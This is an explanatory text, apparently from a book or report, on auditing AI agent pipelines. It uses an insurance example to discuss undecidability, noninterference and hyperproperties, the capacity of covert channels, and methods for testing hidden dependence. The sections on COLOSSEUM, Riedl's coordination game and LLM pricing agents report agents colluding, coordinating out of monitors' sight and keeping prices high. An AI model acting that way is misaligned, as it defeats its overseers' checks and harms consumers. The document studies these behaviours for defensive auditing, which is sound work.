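A filter that examines each program before the agent runs it has a related limit. Franco and Gershenson count a program as dangerous if it always behaves like a known dangerous program, even if its code differs. No algorithm can always decide whether two programs behave alike, so no filter can block every dangerous program and allow all others. A filter can still block every dangerous program if it also blocks some harmless ones.

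Real agents have limited memory and time, so predicting their behavior is possible in principle, but it can take far too long. If a verifier can test an agent but cannot inspect its code, and the agent's context has ten entries with 1,000 possible values each, the verifier needs more than 10³⁰ observations in the worst case. Prediction is still hard when the verifier has the agent's description, because the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method is always fast. Franco and Gershenson also conclude that agents can be safe separately but unsafe together.

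Despite these results, an auditor can still check a finished trace. To find out whether the pipeline sent a quote on losses above $250,000 without approval, a program can read the events in order, keep a running total and note any approval. The check always ends because the trace is finite and each comparison is simple. The program does not have to predict what the agent will do or whether another program will stop.

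A monitor avoids the problem in the same way, by checking only the events so far and one proposed action. Soteria does check future paths, but only in plans written in a restricted language without loops. Dafny may still fail to verify a plan within the time limit, and Soteria then relies on its monitor.

A finished trace is enough to check a rule only if the rule concerns events the trace records. Suppose the insurer lets a model write and run its own code. The trace can show whether the code deleted a customer's file during that run, but no algorithm can always determine whether the same code would delete a file given different input. The insurer can still restrict which files the code can open and record each file it opens.

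## Can steps coordinate in ways that checks on single steps miss?

Some rules cannot be checked even with a complete trace of one run. Suppose the insurer decides that a broker's opinion of an applicant must not affect the referral decision. The extraction model reads the broker's letter along with the loss runs and passes its descriptions of the losses to later steps. The letter could influence those descriptions, and through them the materiality labels, even if every record has the right date and amount.

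This is an example of hidden coordination, a dependence between steps that affects the outcome but is not visible in the declared meaning of what they pass to each other. It can arise in several ways:

- Steps may respond alike because they use the same model or had similar training. Shared errors are one result, and shared preferences are another.
- Steps may settle into a joint pattern by responding to each other's results over and over.
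- A step may deliberately pass on information outside the declared meaning of its output, for a later step to act on.

An insurer that looks only for deliberate signalling would miss the cases that involve no intent, which can damage its decisions just as much.

### Why one trace is not enough

Computer security has a precise definition for the broker rule, called noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer introduced it in 1982 for systems that handle secret and public information. Under noninterference, secret inputs must not affect what a user without clearance can observe. In the insurance example, the letter corresponds to the secret input and the referral decision to the public output.

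We can compare two imaginary deterministic pipelines. Each processes the application with $283,000 of losses, including the $48,000 theft, once with the letter and once without it.

| | With the letter | Without the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline A | Theft immaterial, total $235,000, automatic quote | Theft immaterial, total $235,000, automatic quote |
| Pipeline B | Theft immaterial, total $235,000, automatic quote | Theft material, total $283,000, goes to a manager |

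Pipeline A ignores the letter and pipeline B does not, but both can produce the same trace when the letter is present. No check of that trace alone can show whether the pipeline that produced it follows the rule. An underwriter might also defend either label for the theft, and then neither of pipeline B's runs would look wrong by itself.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave rules of this kind a general theory. They describe a system by the set T of all traces it can produce. An ordinary rule about traces is a set P of acceptable traces, and the system satisfies it if every trace in T is also in P:

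T ⊆ P.

The $250,000 referral rule has this form, so an auditor can check the traces one at a time. A hyperproperty H is instead a set of acceptable systems, each represented by its whole set of traces. The system satisfies it if

T ∈ H.

Noninterference is a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider's version requires that, for every trace t in T, T also contains a trace t′ with no secret inputs and the same public events as t. Pipeline B fails because its run with the letter ends in an automatic quote, and no run without the letter does.

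Limits on averages are also hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a limit on the mean response time over all runs, where whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. A minimum pass rate for the extraction step is a hyperproperty for the same reason. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) adds requirements about knowledge and robustness, and surveys the formal languages that researchers have since developed for hyperproperties.

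A change that looks safe can also break a hyperproperty. In another of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, a system randomly outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is. A new version that always outputs the secret bit produces only outputs that the old version could have produced, but it reveals the secret every time. A model update that makes a step more consistent could break the broker rule in the same way, even if every new output would have passed the old tests.

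### Secure parts can make an insecure system

Goguen and Meseguer's definition applies to systems without randomness. McCullough extended it to systems whose outputs vary and called the result generalized noninterference. Zakinthinos and Lee (1997) explain in *A General Theory of Security Properties* that if secret inputs are added to or removed from any possible run, there must be a possible run with the new secret inputs and the same public events, although its secret outputs may differ.

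McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that two systems can each have this property and still leak secrets once someone connects them. A lecture from UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) illustrates the problem with three small programs called Louie, Dewey and Hughie. Louie and Dewey may handle only public information, while Hughie reads a secret bit. Louie and Dewey each send messages to Hughie through a separate mailbox, which holds one message. A program that tries to send another has to wait until Hughie empties its mailbox.

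1. Louie sends two messages and then writes 0 to a public output. Dewey sends two messages and then writes 1.
2. Hughie reads the secret bit. If it is 0, Hughie takes a message from Louie's mailbox, and if it is 1, from Dewey's.
3. If the bit is 0, Louie can send the second message and write 0, while Dewey is still waiting. If the bit is 1, Dewey writes 1 and Louie waits.

The public output is now a copy of the secret bit. Yet each program is secure by itself, because Louie and Dewey receive no input they could leak, and Hughie produces no output. The secret leaks through which program has to wait, not through the content of the messages, so checking every message would find nothing.

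The waiting acts as feedback from Hughie to the other two programs, and feedback is a common cause of such failures. McLean, in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, found that several security properties survive when one system passes its output to another and gets nothing back, but that feedback can destroy many of them. Zakinthinos and Lee proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives connections without feedback. Some stricter properties also survive feedback, including restrictiveness, which McCullough (1990) describes in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, also showed that two programs can each meet the condition that practical tools such as Jif and JSFlow enforce and still form an insecure system when they run side by side.

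The insurance pipeline mostly passes data forwards, which is safer, but a retry that sends an application from the merging step back to extraction adds feedback. The theorems help only if each part already has the property, and nobody can prove that part of a model call's input has no effect on its output.

Generalized noninterference is also too weak for a pipeline, since it considers only which outcomes are possible. Suppose the broker's letter lowers the chance of a referral from 90% to 10%. Both decisions are still possible with and without the letter, so the pipeline could satisfy the definition. Zakinthinos and Lee acknowledge that even a much stricter property allows leaks through probabilities. The insurer needs a rule about probabilities instead:

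P(referral | losses, letter) = P(referral | losses, no letter).

This is still a hyperproperty, and testing it takes many runs.

### How much can a field carry?

Restricting the values a step can return in a field limits how much information it can pass to later steps beyond what the field is for. A field with k permitted values can carry at most k distinct messages, or log₂ k bits. If a step fills in n such fields, there are kⁿ combinations, so the limit is n × log₂ k bits.

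| Output | Permitted values | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Materiality label | 2 | 1 bit |
| Follow-up action | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Cause of loss | 4 | 2 bits |
| Amount in whole dollars, below $1 million | 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits |
| Note of 50 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 100,000⁵⁰ | 830 bits |

These are upper limits on what a model could secretly send. A note would hold less hidden information than its limit, because most sequences of 50 tokens are gibberish and most of the information in a real note is the content that the insurer wants. Small fields also add up, so the 40 materiality labels in an application with 40 losses can together carry up to 40 bits.

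Suppose the materiality model writes a 50-token reason for each label, and the program puts these reasons into the referral model's prompt. The insurer could replace each reason with one of eight codes, such as "repeated losses", and a page number from 1 to 6. That leaves 48 combinations, or 5.6 bits, which is less than 1% of the most a 50-token reason could carry. A tester could also run the referral step with all 48 combinations, which is impossible with free text.

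However, the codes leave out useful facts. A note might explain that both thefts happened through the same side door and that the applicant has since replaced the lock. With only the code "repeated losses" and a page number, the manager would have to find this in the documents, and might not look. As a compromise, the program could show the manager the full reason but give later models only the code, so that they couldn't respond to the wording.

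The insurer can remove some capacity without losing anything useful. If code can calculate a value, such as the total, the program should do so instead of accepting the model's figure. Sorting the losses by date removes any information in their order. But an amount field must keep its million possible values because real amounts vary that much.

Counting permitted values accounts only for information in the fields, so it would have missed the leak in the UC Davis example, where the information was in the timing.

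### Giving two agents a private channel

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when two agents in a team can talk privately. The agents had to schedule meetings, divide up software tasks or arrange hospital transfers. They discussed their plans over several rounds, then each chose its own actions. The team's goal was to maximise a joint score, which the researchers could split into a score for each agent.

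To see whether the pair with the private channel favoured itself, Nakamura and colleagues calculated each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have scored by changing only its own choice. The pair's advantage is

average regret of the other agents − average regret of the pair.

They compared this with a control group in which all the agents used one public channel. A model judge also read the messages and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5. The two agents had ordinary cooperative instructions in the unprompted version and instructions to maximise their own combined score in the prompted version.

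| Change from the control group | Unprompted | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pairs gained an advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The prompted results show that most of these models will collude when told to. The unprompted count is much weaker evidence. If the private channel made no difference, each model would be about as likely to show a rise as a fall, so the chance of at least 11 of 19 showing a rise would be about 32%, and the chance of at least 15 doing so would be about 1%.

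The unprompted pairs may also have gained because they could talk more. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of the extra communication. One unprompted message they print looks like good teamwork: an agent claims a task that suits it and suggests that the other take a different one to avoid duplication.

Reading messages was a poor way to find out which pairs had gained. Across the 19 models, the change in the collusion rating was weakly negatively correlated with the change in advantage (−0.24 without prompting and −0.14 with it). Some agents planned to collude but then often chose non-collusive actions. An auditor therefore needs to examine both messages and actions.

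In the hospital task, pairs of agents told to pursue their own aims succeeded more reliably when one of them controlled the shared resources. Auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records both significantly reduced collusion.

These teams differ from the insurance pipeline, whose steps do not hold conversations or receive separate scores. The results are more relevant to teams of agents that divide up a project and message one another. The researchers also knew in advance which agents might collude, whereas an auditor usually doesn't.

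The audit contains little about agents that pass covert messages over a monitored channel. Nakamura and colleagues cite earlier work that produced this behaviour by training pairs of models for it, which is very different from finding it in an ordinary pipeline.

### Coordination with one bit of feedback

Agents can coordinate without any private channel. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of ten agents play a game in which each chose a number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents did not know the group's size or each other's guesses. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

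If every agent responds in the same way, the total swings between too high and too low. The group succeeds only if some agents adjust more than others. Riedl used mutual information, I(X; Y), to look for this kind of joint behaviour. It measures how many bits of information about Y can be learned from X.

A simple example shows why looking at agents separately can miss it. Let A and B be two fair coin flips, and let Y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Then

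I(A; Y) = 0, I(B; Y) = 0, but I(A, B; Y) = 1.

The two flips together determine Y, but either one alone gives no information about it. If A and B were the outputs of two steps and Y were the final decision, a check on only one step could not detect any connection with the decision.

One of Riedl's measures compares the group as a whole with its members. If Vₜ is the group's error in round t, and Xₖ,ₜ is the guess of agent k relative to an equal share of the target, the measure is

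S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

A positive value means that the group's current error provides more information about its next error than the sum of the information from each agent's guess. Such estimates tend to be too high when there is little data, so Riedl compared them with results from shuffled data.

The main experiment had 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents. Only about 3.5% of the groups reached the 5% significance level individually, which is no more than chance would produce. But a test that combined all the groups gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. The evidence for coordination therefore comes entirely from pooling many runs, and an auditor with the records of one group would probably have found nothing.

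Riedl also tested two variations of the prompt. One gave each agent a personality, and the other also told it to think about what the other agents might do. The guesses of three agents together helped to predict the group's next error only when the agents received this instruction. Yet the success rate did not differ significantly among the three prompts, so a regression test that compared only pass rates would have missed this change in how the agents worked together.

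This coordination was useful for the task, and Riedl does not attribute it to humanlike thinking. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses Riedl's study to argue that researchers should test whether a group does more than its parts before claiming that it does. The agents in the game had many rounds to adjust to one another, unlike the steps in a pipeline that handles each application once. A pipeline is more like the game if it has long retry loops or if its steps keep notes from one application to the next.

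### Pricing agents that avoid competition

In a market, agents' joint behavior can harm people outside the group. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits. It also wrote down plans and insights, which the program put into its next prompt. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

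Fish and colleagues told each agent to maximise long-run profit. They did not suggest colluding, avoiding price wars or punishing a rival, and did not reveal that the rival was a computer program. They ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. One repeated the importance of profit, and the other mentioned that lower prices usually increase the number of units sold. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, and with the first, total profits came close to what a monopolist could have earned.

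To find out why, Fish and colleagues looked at the agents' written plans. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. But a plan may not be the real reason for an action, so they also tested whether the plans affected prices. In each of 3,024 interventions, they returned a run to an early period, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights, and let it set a price. The interventions covered three such sentences, both agents, and twelve points in each of the 42 runs. The agents set substantially higher prices than they had originally.

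The original experiment used a model from 2023, but Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold for GPT-5.2 and when the firms use different pricing agents. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found related behaviour in a game where firms choose how much to produce. The agents divided the markets between them.

A check on one price would not reveal the problem, because a high price can be reasonable. The pattern is in how the agents respond to each other, which depends on repeated contact and memory. The steps in the insurance pipeline have no such contact and no profits of their own. Conditions would be much closer to the experiment if several insurers used models to set prices and those models had access to one another's quotes. An auditor who examined one insurer's pipeline would then see only part of the interaction.

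### How to test for hidden dependence

The insurer can test for hidden dependence by changing something that should not matter and checking whether the result changes. For the broker rule, it would run the same applications with and without the letter. Applications near the $250,000 limit are the most informative, because even a small influence can change the decision there.

The pipeline's decisions also vary when nothing has changed, so one pair of runs proves little. Suppose the letter lowers the referral rate on these applications from 90% to 80%. The insurer needs a two-sided test, because the letter could either raise or lower the rate. Detecting this drop with 80% power at the 5% level takes about 200 runs of each version. The insurer should also compare two batches with identical letters to see how often its method raises a false alarm.

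If the letter does have an effect, the tester next needs to find where it enters. The tester can take the merging step's recorded output, reword the descriptions without changing their meaning, and run only the later steps. If the decisions change, the materiality model is responding to wording. Someone has to confirm that the rewording kept all the relevant facts, because otherwise the model may be reacting to a real difference. Fish and colleagues ran the same kind of test when they replaced the agents' plans.

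The insurer can also replace the model in one step. Suppose it tries models M and N in the merging and materiality steps, and records the share of borderline applications that get an automatic quote. With made-up results:

| | Materiality uses M | Materiality uses N |
|---|---|---|
| Merging uses M | 30% | 12% |
| Merging uses N | 13% | 11% |

Compared with using N in both steps, using M only for merging adds 1 percentage point, and using M only for materiality adds 2. If these effects added up, using M in both steps would give 14%. The actual figure is 30%, so 16 points come from the combination.

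The two steps could produce this result without coordinating, because model M may interpret its own phrasing more accurately or make the same error in both steps. The tester can narrow down the explanation by looking only at applications where both merging models produced identical dates, amounts and causes. If the materiality labels still depend on which model did the merging, the materiality model must be responding to something else in the records, such as the descriptions. The two models should also be about equally capable, since a difference in ability could produce a similar pattern.

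Such tests can reveal a dependence but cannot rule one out, because they cover only the changes that someone thought to make. They can also easily miss rare effects. If the letter matters for only one application in 10,000, a test with 200 different applications has about a 2% chance of including one where it does.

The insurer can act without proving intent, but the best repair depends on the cause. If both steps share a habit, using a different model in one of them may help. If the steps have adapted to each other over many rounds, the insurer can remove the feedback or stored notes that let them adapt. If a later model responds to wording that should not matter, the simplest repair is to stop giving it that text.
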